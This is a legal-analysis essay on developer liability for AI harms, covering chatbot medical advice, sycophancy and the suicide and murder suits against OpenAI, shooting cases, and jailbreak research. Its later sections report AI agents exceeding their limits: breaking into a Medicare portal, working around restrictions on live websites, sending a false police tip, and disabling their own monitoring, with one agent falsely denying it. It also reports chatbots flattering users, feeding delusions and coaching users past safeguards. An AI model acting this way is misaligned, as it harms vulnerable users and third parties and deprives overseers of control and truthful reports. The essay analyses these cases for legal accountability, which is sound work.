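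ArentFox Schiff also describes two studies of chatbots' health advice. In a trial by the Oxford Internet Institute, more than 1,200 people used chatbots to work through medical scenarios and chose the right course of action less than half the time. Users left out symptoms, and the chatbots failed to ask about them. When researchers gave the chatbots the full details, the chatbots identified the condition in 94% of cases. Researchers at Mount Sinai found that ChatGPT Health, a later OpenAI product, understated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies.

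Both studies appeared in 2026, so they can't prove what OpenAI knew before the embolism, but they could help show what a reasonable test would have found. The Oxford study also points to a precaution with a fairly small burden, making the model ask about other symptoms before it reassures anyone. Winters wants the court to order hard-coded refusals to diagnose or treat, which would burden users more because they would lose the correct answers too. OpenAI could cite the Oxford study's finding that people did no better with an ordinary web search, although Winters says ChatGPT gave him a specific diagnosis and plan.

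Causation may be the hardest element to prove. According to the complaint, the pastor's doctors attributed the clot to long periods of immobility while he followed the chatbot's advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* also reports an allegation that the advice made him delay seeking care. To prove that the delay mattered, he would need evidence that a doctor would have recognised the danger in time.

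Winters also argues negligence per se, alleging that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence. New York's highest court rejected a similar argument in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), where an unlicensed chiropractor had allegedly paralysed a patient. The court reasoned that the missing licence didn't prove that the treatment was unskilled, though the state later changed that rule by statute. Timing is a further problem for Winters, because California's AB 489, which bars AI systems from implying that they hold a healthcare licence, took effect about six months after his embolism.

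In May 2026, OpenAI announced a model with 71% fewer factual problems in health answers, after more than 260 physicians helped review responses. ArentFox Schiff presents the improvement as a sign of what GPT-4o lacked. California's rule on later fixes would stop Winters from using the improvement to prove negligence.

### An airline's chatbot

The best-known ruling against a company over a chatbot's false answer concerned a deployer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in November 2022. It told him he could claim the discount within 90 days of buying his ticket. The airline's actual policy, stated on a page linked from the chatbot's answer, didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

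Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that Air Canada owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was more reliable than another, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

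Moffatt lost only money, which would usually defeat a negligence claim. He won because the law makes an exception for careless statements within certain relationships, including this one between a business and its customer. Rivers needed no evidence of industry custom because an airline knows its own fares and can check the information about them on its website. By contrast, a model's developer can't check every client's refund policy.

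The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model. The decision would still support a claim against the methotrexate patient's pharmacy, which presented the answer as its own. It would help her much less against the developer, though the developer could also have checked a drug dose, unlike an airline's refund policy.

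### What OpenAI knew about sycophancy, and when

Researchers had documented sycophancy before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in five AI assistants from several companies. They attributed it partly to training on human ratings, because people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that flatters their views to a correct one.

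There was less evidence that this could endanger vulnerable users. In 2023 the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard speculated in a journal editorial that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. The same year, Belgian newspapers reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on an app called Chai. In October 2024, the mother of Sewell Setzer brought the *Garcia* suit against Character.AI.

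OpenAI acquired much more direct evidence in the spring of 2025. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, and three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become, in OpenAI's words, "overly supportive but disingenuous" (Lawdragon, 2026). The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, which weakened other training signals that had kept flattery in check. The new version did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and users in a trial liked it. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. It released the update anyway, and later wrote that this had been "the wrong call".

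That account is useful to plaintiffs because it describes a warning the company overrode, a test it lacked and a fix that took days. OpenAI also acknowledged that sycophancy could raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. But the account can't show what the company knew before writing it, and Adam Raine had died two weeks before the update.

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raine family sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may "degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, the model might point a user to a helpline at first but many messages later give an answer it should have withheld. In October the company estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1.2 million of about 800 million people, have conversations with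 explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that another 0.07%, or about 560,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

| Date | Event | Evidence of what OpenAI knew before Adam Raine's death (11 April 2025)? | Before the Soelberg deaths (5 August 2025)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Sharma and colleagues publish their study | Yes | Yes |
| May 2025 | OpenAI explains the withdrawn update | No | Yes |
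| August 2025 | OpenAI acknowledges that safeguards weaken | Only if it had learned this earlier | Probably |
| October 2025 | OpenAI estimates how many users are at risk | Only if earlier data showed the same | Only if earlier data showed the same |

OpenAI wrote in August that it had learned about the weakness "over time", so the families' lawyers will want documents showing when it learned. The rules on later repairs wouldn't keep the statement from a jury, because it describes a problem and isn't a repair. If the company had never counted its at-risk users before October, the families could argue that a reasonable developer with hundreds of millions of users would have done so.

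Industry custom partly supports OpenAI's defense. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and Anthropic reported that every model except OpenAI's o3 had some problem with sycophancy. A jury could take this as evidence that nobody had solved the problem. But OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025, so the Soelberg plaintiffs can argue that the company already had a safer design. OpenAI could reply that o3 reasons at length before it answers, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

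Customers' preferences also give a reason to distrust the custom. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the model that gave them again. The economic argument for deferring to custom depends on customers leaving a company that omits a worthwhile precaution. Here customers seem to prefer sycophantic answers, so competition may make the hazard worse.

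### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide. His parents allege in their complaint that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, became his closest confidant. They allege that it validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from telling his family, answered questions about methods and offered to help write a note. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody intervened. In an amended complaint, they accuse the company of twice relaxing its rules on such conversations in the year before he died.

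No court has found any of this to be true. Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*, a commentary from soon after the family sued, considers the alleged facts damaging but points out that the complaint quotes none of the model's attempts to send Adam to other people for help. It also criticises policymakers and safety researchers, because neither the EU's AI Act nor the main American state AI laws and bills of the time mentioned sycophancy. That omission does little to help OpenAI, since negligence law doesn't require a legislature to identify a danger first.

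OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025. It denied causing Adam's death and raised several defences:

- **Misuse.** OpenAI argues that Adam broke its terms, which barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. He got past some of them by claiming to be writing fiction. The family alleges that ChatGPT itself suggested this excuse. Either way, a teenager pretending to write a story is among the most predictable workarounds, and manufacturers have to design for foreseeable misuse.
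- **Crisis referrals.** The company counts more than 100 occasions on which ChatGPT told Adam to seek help. This is real evidence of care. It also suggests that the software kept recognising the danger, so the family can ask why the only response was another referral.
- **Prior risk factors.** OpenAI says that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. This could persuade a jury that he might have died anyway. It is a poor argument about foreseeability, because people with such histories are exactly the users whom crisis safeguards are for.

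OpenAI can also cite older California cases on causation. *Tate v. Canonica* (1960) held that a suicide breaks the chain of causation if the defendant's negligence left the person able to understand and control the act, but not if it produced an uncontrollable impulse. The rule is easier on plaintiffs when the defendant intended to cause serious distress. The amended complaint alleges deliberate misconduct, which might help the family qualify for that easier rule, although deliberately relaxing a safeguard is different from intending to hurt a user.

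In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. It worried that such a duty would discourage people from offering informal counselling. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a state appeal court rejected a claim that Ozzy Osbourne's music had caused a listener's suicide. The Raines can distinguish *Nally* because they allege encouragement as well as a missing referral, and *McCollum* because a song, unlike a chatbot, doesn't respond to the person listening to it.

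The family's proposed precautions would place very different burdens on OpenAI. Bloomberg Government reports an allegation that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If that is true, the family will have little trouble proving that OpenAI could have blocked those conversations. Whether cutting off a suicidal user makes him safer is a harder question, and OpenAI could reasonably fear that it doesn't.

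Human review avoids that problem but is expensive at full scale. Spending ten minutes on each of the 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal planning in a week would take 200,000 hours, or 5,000 full-time reviewers, and would cost $500 million a year at $100,000 per reviewer. Reviewing only the 1% with the most alarming records would take 50 reviewers and cost $5 million a year. If Adam's messages did set off 377 flags, he would very probably have been in that group.

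The case has made little legal progress. The Raines and the bank representing Suzanne Adams's estate opposed joining the coordinated proceeding. The San Francisco Superior Court overruled them in February 2026 and barred further challenges to the complaints until the combined cases had a judge. Judge Ethan Schulman has since taken over. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, the families were still waiting in November to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

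### The Soelberg cases

On 5 August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. Fortune (2025) reports that her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in California state court that December. Later that month Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued OpenAI in federal court.

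Both suits allege that GPT-4o fed Soelberg's paranoia over hundreds of hours of conversation. The chatbot allegedly told him that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The federal complaint also blames ChatGPT's memory feature, which carried his beliefs from one conversation to the next. Hagens Berman, which represents Soelberg's estate, acknowledges that his mental health had been declining since 2018 and that he had previously shown suicidal behaviour. OpenAI will presumably use that history as it has used Adam Raine's.

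These plaintiffs have better evidence than the Raines that OpenAI knew of the risk, because OpenAI had explained the withdrawn update three months before the deaths. In June 2025 the *New York Times* also described users whose delusions ChatGPT seemed to deepen, including a man police had shot dead. OpenAI told the paper it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might reinforce harmful behaviour.

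Some of OpenAI's usual defences do not apply to the mother's claim, because she never accepted its terms or misused its product. But her son's decision to kill her is a more plausible superseding cause than anything in the Raine case. The son's estate faces a different problem, because a jury may assign much of the responsibility to him.

In the only significant ruling so far, on 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case. OpenAI had asked him to do so because the state case covered the same events. Hagens Berman's website lists the ruling as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", which is accurate but could mislead, because Seeborg decided only that both cases could proceed at once. He didn't rule on duty, foreseeability or causation. The firm now lists William Orrick as the presiding judge.

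One of Seeborg's reasons does bear on foreseeability. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports his view that a claim over a missing warning depends on the specific risks a defendant knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI could therefore argue that it knew about suicidal users but not that a user might attack his family. This argument is reasonable for the warning claim, because a notice about suicide wouldn't have told Adams that she was in danger. It is weaker for the design claim, because the main precaution would have been to stop the model from endorsing paranoid beliefs, and one reason to do that is that people act on such beliefs by harming themselves or someone else.

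### The other suits

In July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers told the San Francisco judge that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). The suits will vary in strength. In one, described in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026), a man with bipolar disorder says the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. Because he survived, he can testify about how the conversations affected him, which no bereaved family can do.

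Focal News reports a Lebanese father's allegation that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to suicide. His case is harder because philosophy has always included dark ideas, and courts are reluctant to treat ideas as defects. His lawyers would do better to focus on how the chatbot handled signs that a child was in danger. The lawyers could also try to rely on SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, if the conversations took place after 2025.

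Eight state attorneys general took a different approach when they sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of falsely advertising ChatGPT as safe. Their examples include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and failures to discourage suicide. A deception claim depends largely on whether the company's statements were true, so the states may not need to prove that OpenAI could have foreseen any particular death. Industry custom would be a weak defence, because a false promise of safety is still false if competitors make it too.

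## Applying the tests to misuse and to agents that exceed their instructions

In most of the suits over suicide and delusion, the injured person had been using the chatbot. People attacked by a user, or harmed by an agent doing something nobody asked it to do, have usually never dealt with the developer. They never accepted its terms and could do nothing to protect themselves. But when a user has committed a crime, the developer will say that the user alone is responsible.

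### The Florida State University suit

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, including Tiru Chabba. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Phoenix Ikner, the student charged with murder, has pleaded not guilty, PBS reports.

According to the *Complaint* (Joshi, 2026), Ikner talked to ChatGPT for months about his loneliness, extremist politics and earlier school shootings. ChatGPT allegedly identified guns in photographs he uploaded and explained how they worked, told him roughly how many deaths would attract national news coverage, and said when the student union was busiest. On the day of the attack, he asked what would happen if there were a shooting at the university, and ChatGPT described how the country would react.

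Joshi alleges that ChatGPT helped with the attack and that OpenAI failed to alert anyone. OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned is much stronger against the second claim. By Joshi's own account, ChatGPT never sent the conversations to a human reviewer, so that claim depends on constructive knowledge. In *Tarasoff*, by contrast, the therapist had heard the plan directly from his patient.

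For the claim that ChatGPT helped, Joshi has to show only that a reasonable developer would have expected some users to seek help with an attack, not that anyone knew about Ikner. OpenAI plainly expected this, since its March 2023 system card for GPT-4 listed "content useful for planning attacks or violence" among the things an early version could produce. A general risk of that kind should be enough for a duty under the Florida test that Judge Conway applied in *Garcia*, though the judge in this case doesn't have to follow her.

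Breach is harder to establish because most of these questions also come from harmless people, such as hunters asking about guns and students asking when the union is crowded. Joshi therefore relies on the combination of questions. She says that OpenAI knew of suitable precautions, such as a memory that tracks risk across conversations and a human moderator who could decide whether to involve the police. ChatGPT's memory allegedly included the fact that Ikner had recently become a Christian, which suggests that it could have included the guns too. But searching every user's history for signs of violence would greatly intrude on users' privacy. It would be much less intrusive to make the model stop answering when someone who has been asking about guns and massacres asks about a shooting on his own campus.

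Joshi may also struggle with factual cause. She says the shotgun failed to fire, so ChatGPT's explanation of how to use it injured nobody. The attack began just before noon, within the busy period ChatGPT had named, but a student hardly needs a chatbot to know that lunchtime is busy. Her allegation that ChatGPT encouraged Ikner's delusions is more promising, because a search engine couldn't have given him that encouragement, although the answers she quotes at length are mostly information.

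Her complaint cites OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering update to GPT-4o, but OpenAI released that update eight days after the shooting. Her allegation that staff warned in 2024 about the model's manipulative style would be more useful, if she can prove it.

She also argues that OpenAI took on a duty to the public by adopting a mission to benefit "all of humanity". Florida recognises duties that a company takes on voluntarily. In *Clay Electric Cooperative v. Johnson* (2003), a truck killed a boy who was walking to his school bus in the dark near a broken street light. The state's highest court held that the company responsible for maintaining the light owed him a duty of care. A promise to maintain street lights is much more definite than a promise to benefit humanity. OpenAI was more specific in August 2025, when it wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it might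 refer a user to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. That statement came four months too late for Joshi. Victims of later attacks can cite it, although the word "might" leaves the company a choice.

OpenAI also raises a First Amendment defence, which Joshi disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers that a hired killer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book, and OpenAI has made no such concession.

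Florida's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting and has sued it for creating "a dangerous public nuisance", according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026) reports that he wants development paused until OpenAI adds more safety measures. A nuisance claim concerns a continuing danger to the public, so he may not need to prove that anyone could have foreseen this attack. But an attack involving an old model is a weak reason to stop work on new ones, which may be safer.

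### A user OpenAI had already banned

Before the attack on a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI knew something about the attacker. It banned her account in June 2025 after she described scenarios involving gun violence, and its staff debated calling the police but decided against it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). She then opened a second account. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people and herself. According to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, the province's own suit alleges that the company's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police.

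In a motion that became public in December, OpenAI denied having the duty that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. If the shooter had not named a victim by June 2025, California's decision in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* supports OpenAI. Altman has written that he is "deeply sorry" the company didn't alert the police. A jury could probably hear this apology, because a party's own statement isn't hearsay when the opposing party offers it as evidence, but the apology doesn't establish that OpenAI had a legal duty to alert them.

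Privacy law might have allowed a warning. The federal Stored Communications Act, where it applies, lets a provider disclose messages to the authorities if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious injury. But the act doesn't require a warning, and a conversation eight months before an attack may not have looked like an emergency.

The families may do better with a narrower complaint, that OpenAI banned a user as dangerous and then let her open a second account. Looking for banned users among new customers is easier than deciding when to call the police. The complaint also avoids *Tarasoff* because it would be about how OpenAI ran its own service. The difficulty is proving causation. OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. It adds that her use fell by over 90%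 after she complained about the newer versions and said she would use another company's AI. If that is right, losing the second account might have changed little.

A chatbot's refusals are a weaker safeguard if it also explains how to avoid them. *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter on getting around its safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. The full conversations should show whether it did.

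Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI would rather defend these cases in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses are. Canadian law could help OpenAI. In *Rankin's Garage & Sales v. J.J.* (2018), two teenagers who had been drinking took an unlocked car from a garage, and one suffered a severe brain injury when the other crashed it. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the garage owed the injured teenager no duty of care because, even if the theft was foreseeable, there was too little evidence that the garage should have expected a thief to drive dangerously. OpenAI had more warning than the garage, since it had banned the user in these cases for describing violence.

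The families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter, which is harder to prove than negligence. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist group's attack by failing to remove the group's content. The court required conscious and culpable participation in the wrongdoing.

Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a North Carolina suit with a more direct allegation, that ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him and escape punishment. If the transcript shows this, the plaintiff's case won't depend on a system that infers danger from months of scattered questions, because the request itself would have revealed the danger.

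### When a user defeats the safeguards

A user's crime is rarely a superseding cause if the developer should have guarded against it. But a developer whose safeguards failed could cite *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), from New York's highest court. An employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine to suit its own production, and a worker injured his hand reaching through it. The court held that a manufacturer doesn't have to design a product "whose safety features may not be circumvented". But in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), it let a claim continue over a forklift whose overhead guard was easy to remove. Together, the decisions suggest that a court should ask how hard the safeguard was to defeat, and whether the developer knew.

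Since at least July 2023, researchers have published evidence that a model's safety training can be bypassed or removed. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), by Andy Zou and colleagues, reported that attacks developed on freely available models also worked against ChatGPT and other commercial chatbots. Zico Kolter, one of the paper's co-authors, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, so the company can hardly claim to be unaware of the finding. In the autumn of 2023, *BadLlama*, by Pranav Gade and colleagues, reported removing the safety training from a downloaded Meta model for under $200.

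Defences have improved too. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported that a set of filters cut the success rate of simulated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The filters made the model refuse 0.38 percentage points more of its ordinary traffic and raised the computing power needed to run it by about 24%. Those figures give a jury an unusually clear measure of the burden, although the filters were aimed at weapons of mass destruction, not at questions about handguns.

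The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had defeated the safeguards of every system it tested. But its experts needed only ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. A developer whose safeguards fail within minutes can therefore expect its models to be compared with rivals' models, such as the two that withstood FAR.AI's attacks.

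| How the user got past the safeguards | Would this probably be a superseding cause? | The developer's best remaining argument |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a simple excuse, such as writing fiction | No | The same answer is useful to many honest users |
| Using a method that researchers had already published | No | It had installed the best defences available |
| Finding a new method after weeks of expert work | Possibly | Its safeguards were reasonable, so it did not breach its duty |
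| Removing the safety training from a downloaded copy | No, if the developer knew how cheap this was | The benefits of publishing the model outweighed the risk |

Evidence that a skilled enough attacker can defeat every known safeguard can also help a developer on breach, because one successful attack then doesn't prove that the developer was careless. The developer can also argue that the attacker would otherwise have used a weaker model, which is a serious problem for a plaintiff trying to prove factual cause.

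### Moonshot's missing training data

The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro so that the model would learn less about hacking. Most safeguards instead try to stop a model from revealing what it has already learned. The removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%.

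Earlier evidence suggested that the approach was feasible. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material about biological threats out of a small model's training data. The filtering used less than 1% of the total computing power and did not noticeably harm the model's other abilities. The model resisted long attempts to teach it the missing material, but it could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Hacking is probably harder to remove than biology because it relies on the same skills as ordinary programming.

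Moonshot's figures measure a drawback of filtering as well as a benefit, since companies that use a model to test their own networks also lose some of its help. The figures can also show why a plaintiff may lose even when a developer skipped a worthwhile precaution. Suppose a criminal uses a rival's unfiltered model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. If filtering would have had the same effect on that model, and real attacks resemble the test, it would have stopped about 10% of the attacks that the model could carry out (9.5 divided by 90.5). The patient's family has to prove that filtering would more likely than not have stopped this one. Without evidence that the attack depended on material that filtering would have removed, they would lose on factual cause.

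Yet a precaution that prevents a tenth of the harm from AI-assisted hacking could easily be worth its cost under the Hand formula. Some courts let patients recover damages for a lost chance of survival even when that chance was below 50%, but they have rarely extended this rule beyond medicine. Developers may therefore have too little reason to adopt precautions that each prevent a small share of attacks.

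Moonshot can show a jury that it gave up some capability for safety, and any rival that calls such filtering impractical would now have to explain why Moonshot could do it. But Moonshot also published the model's weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), when the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. A victim could argue that publishing the weights at all was careless.

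### Agents that work around restrictions

When an agent exceeds its instructions, the developer may have no criminal to blame. OpenAI had already reported such behaviour in September 2024. The system card for its o1 model described a hacking exercise in which part of the test had failed to start, and the model exploited a fault in the surrounding system to get the answer anyway. Although this happened in a test, it showed that a model might try to get around an obstacle.

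By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The best documented case happened on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or deleted anything.

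OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its staff knew of it. OpenAI could reasonably say that nobody can read billions of logs as they appear. But the review shows that a search was possible, so a plaintiff would ask why an automated search wasn't already running. The delay after staff knew is harder to defend. If criminals had used the same weakness in the portal during those weeks, their victims could have argued that OpenAI knew of the danger and could have reduced it with an email.

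Anthropic reported similar behaviour on 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one July case, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police marked it as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

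Eleven days after Anthropic's report, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company had no satisfying explanation. The practical lesson for other developers is to put monitoring where the agent can't change it and not to rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

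### What every developer now has reason to expect

These disclosures matter most for accidents that haven't happened yet. Their effect depends on when each developer could have known about them.

| Date | What the evidence showed | Who had reason to know |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | A model exploited a fault in its test system to finish a task | Any developer that read OpenAI's system card |
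| 12 August 2026 at the latest | An agent had broken into a real government website during routine research | OpenAI |
| 24 September 2026 | The same breach, by then in the news | Every developer |
| 9 October 2026 | A second company's models had worked around restrictions on real websites | Every developer |
| 20 October 2026 | Agents had weakened the monitoring meant to catch them | Every developer |

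Suppose that in January 2027 a smaller company asks its agent to research hospital waiting times. The agent breaks into a hospital's booking system and deletes some appointments, and a patient dies after missing an operation. The company can't plausibly say that nobody expects a research agent to attack a website. It would also have a weak argument that earlier agents only read data while this one deleted it, because OpenAI disclosed in an email to the Australian government that its agent had also created a small test file on the server. A program that can write to someone else's computer may be able to damage what is there, and that risk is one reason to keep it out.

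The company could argue that its own model is different, as manufacturers do when a plaintiff cites other accidents. That argument would be more convincing if OpenAI alone had reported such behaviour. Two companies have found it in separately trained models, so a reasonable developer would at least test for it. If the tests find nothing and the agent later misbehaves, the company will still have good evidence of care.

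The disclosures don't make every possible accident foreseeable. The fact that one agent broke into websites to find information is poor evidence that another will, for example, threaten an employee. California's ban on the autonomy defence doesn't change this, because defendants can still dispute foreseeability.

### Whether offline testing could become the expected precaution

Anthropic's suspension of internet access shows that a leading developer thought it could manage without live access, at least for a time, though this isn't yet an industry custom. Plaintiffs can use the suspension against other companies more easily than against Anthropic. The federal rule on later repairs would bar them from using it to prove that Anthropic was negligent in July, but most federal courts don't apply that rule to repairs by someone who isn't being sued. In *Diehl v. Blaw-Knox* (2004), for example,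 a road-building machine backed over a worker, and his employer later made changes to it. An appeals court held that the jury should have heard about those changes because the worker was suing the manufacturer, not his employer.

The burden of testing offline includes both inconvenience and the risk of missing a fault that appears after release, because an agent that will use the web for customers may behave differently on a copy of it. An unconvincing copy could also reveal to the model that it is being tested. A developer might therefore argue that cutting off access makes its own tests safer but puts its customers at greater risk.

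A company could take intermediate precautions, such as limiting an agent to a list of approved sites or making it ask before submitting a form. A list would probably have prevented the false police tip, but it might not have prevented the Medicare breach, because a portal of health statistics is an obvious site to approve for research on medical spending. Preventing that breach would have required a monitor that could recognise an attack and cut the connection, or a copy of the data for the agent to work from.

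A jury should probably expect the most care from companies that test powerful agents without their normal safeguards, because these agents are the most likely to do damage and no customer needs them to use the live web. For an ordinary agent with its safeguards on, supervised web access may be enough. If several leading developers keep their evaluations offline through 2027, a company that doesn't will need a better reason than convenience. But Anthropic may restore web access once it has better controls, and those controls would then be a more useful comparison than offline testing.

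### Harm from models that never leave the company

The Medicare agent was internal, so OpenAI hadn't sold or supplied it to anyone. That makes product liability a poor fit, but it simplifies a negligence claim. The company chose the task, the safeguards and the internet connection, so it can't blame a deployer for switching off a safeguard or a user for ignoring a warning. Duty should rarely be in doubt if someone is physically hurt, because the claim concerns the company's own activity rather than a failure to control a stranger.

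Evidence is harder to obtain, because outsiders don't see internal models or their logs. California's SB 53 helps a little by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. These summaries may not be public, and they needn't discuss smaller accidents. Custom is also hard to establish, because companies disclose much less about how they restrict models internally than about how they test them for release.

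Strict liability may also suit internal use better than public chatbots, because few companies run unreleased models with their safeguards removed. But in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability to a chemical spill from a railway car because ordinary care could have prevented it. If working from offline copies would prevent most break-ins, a court following Posner would require the victims to prove negligence.

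The agent incidents disclosed so far would make poor negligence claims because negligence law seldom compensates purely financial loss, such as the cost of investigating a breach. For trespass claims, the California Supreme Court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that unwanted use of a computer system must damage the system or impair its operation. Computer-fraud statutes generally require intentional access, and it is unclear whose intention would count if an agent picked its own target. The proposed SAFE AI Act would address this gap by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

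In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop for its users. Amazon alleged that the agent entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity answered that it was acting for customers who had given their permission. The case could help decide whether a website's owner can exclude agents. It won't settle who pays when an agent does something its developer tried to prevent, because Comet was doing what Perplexity had built it to do.
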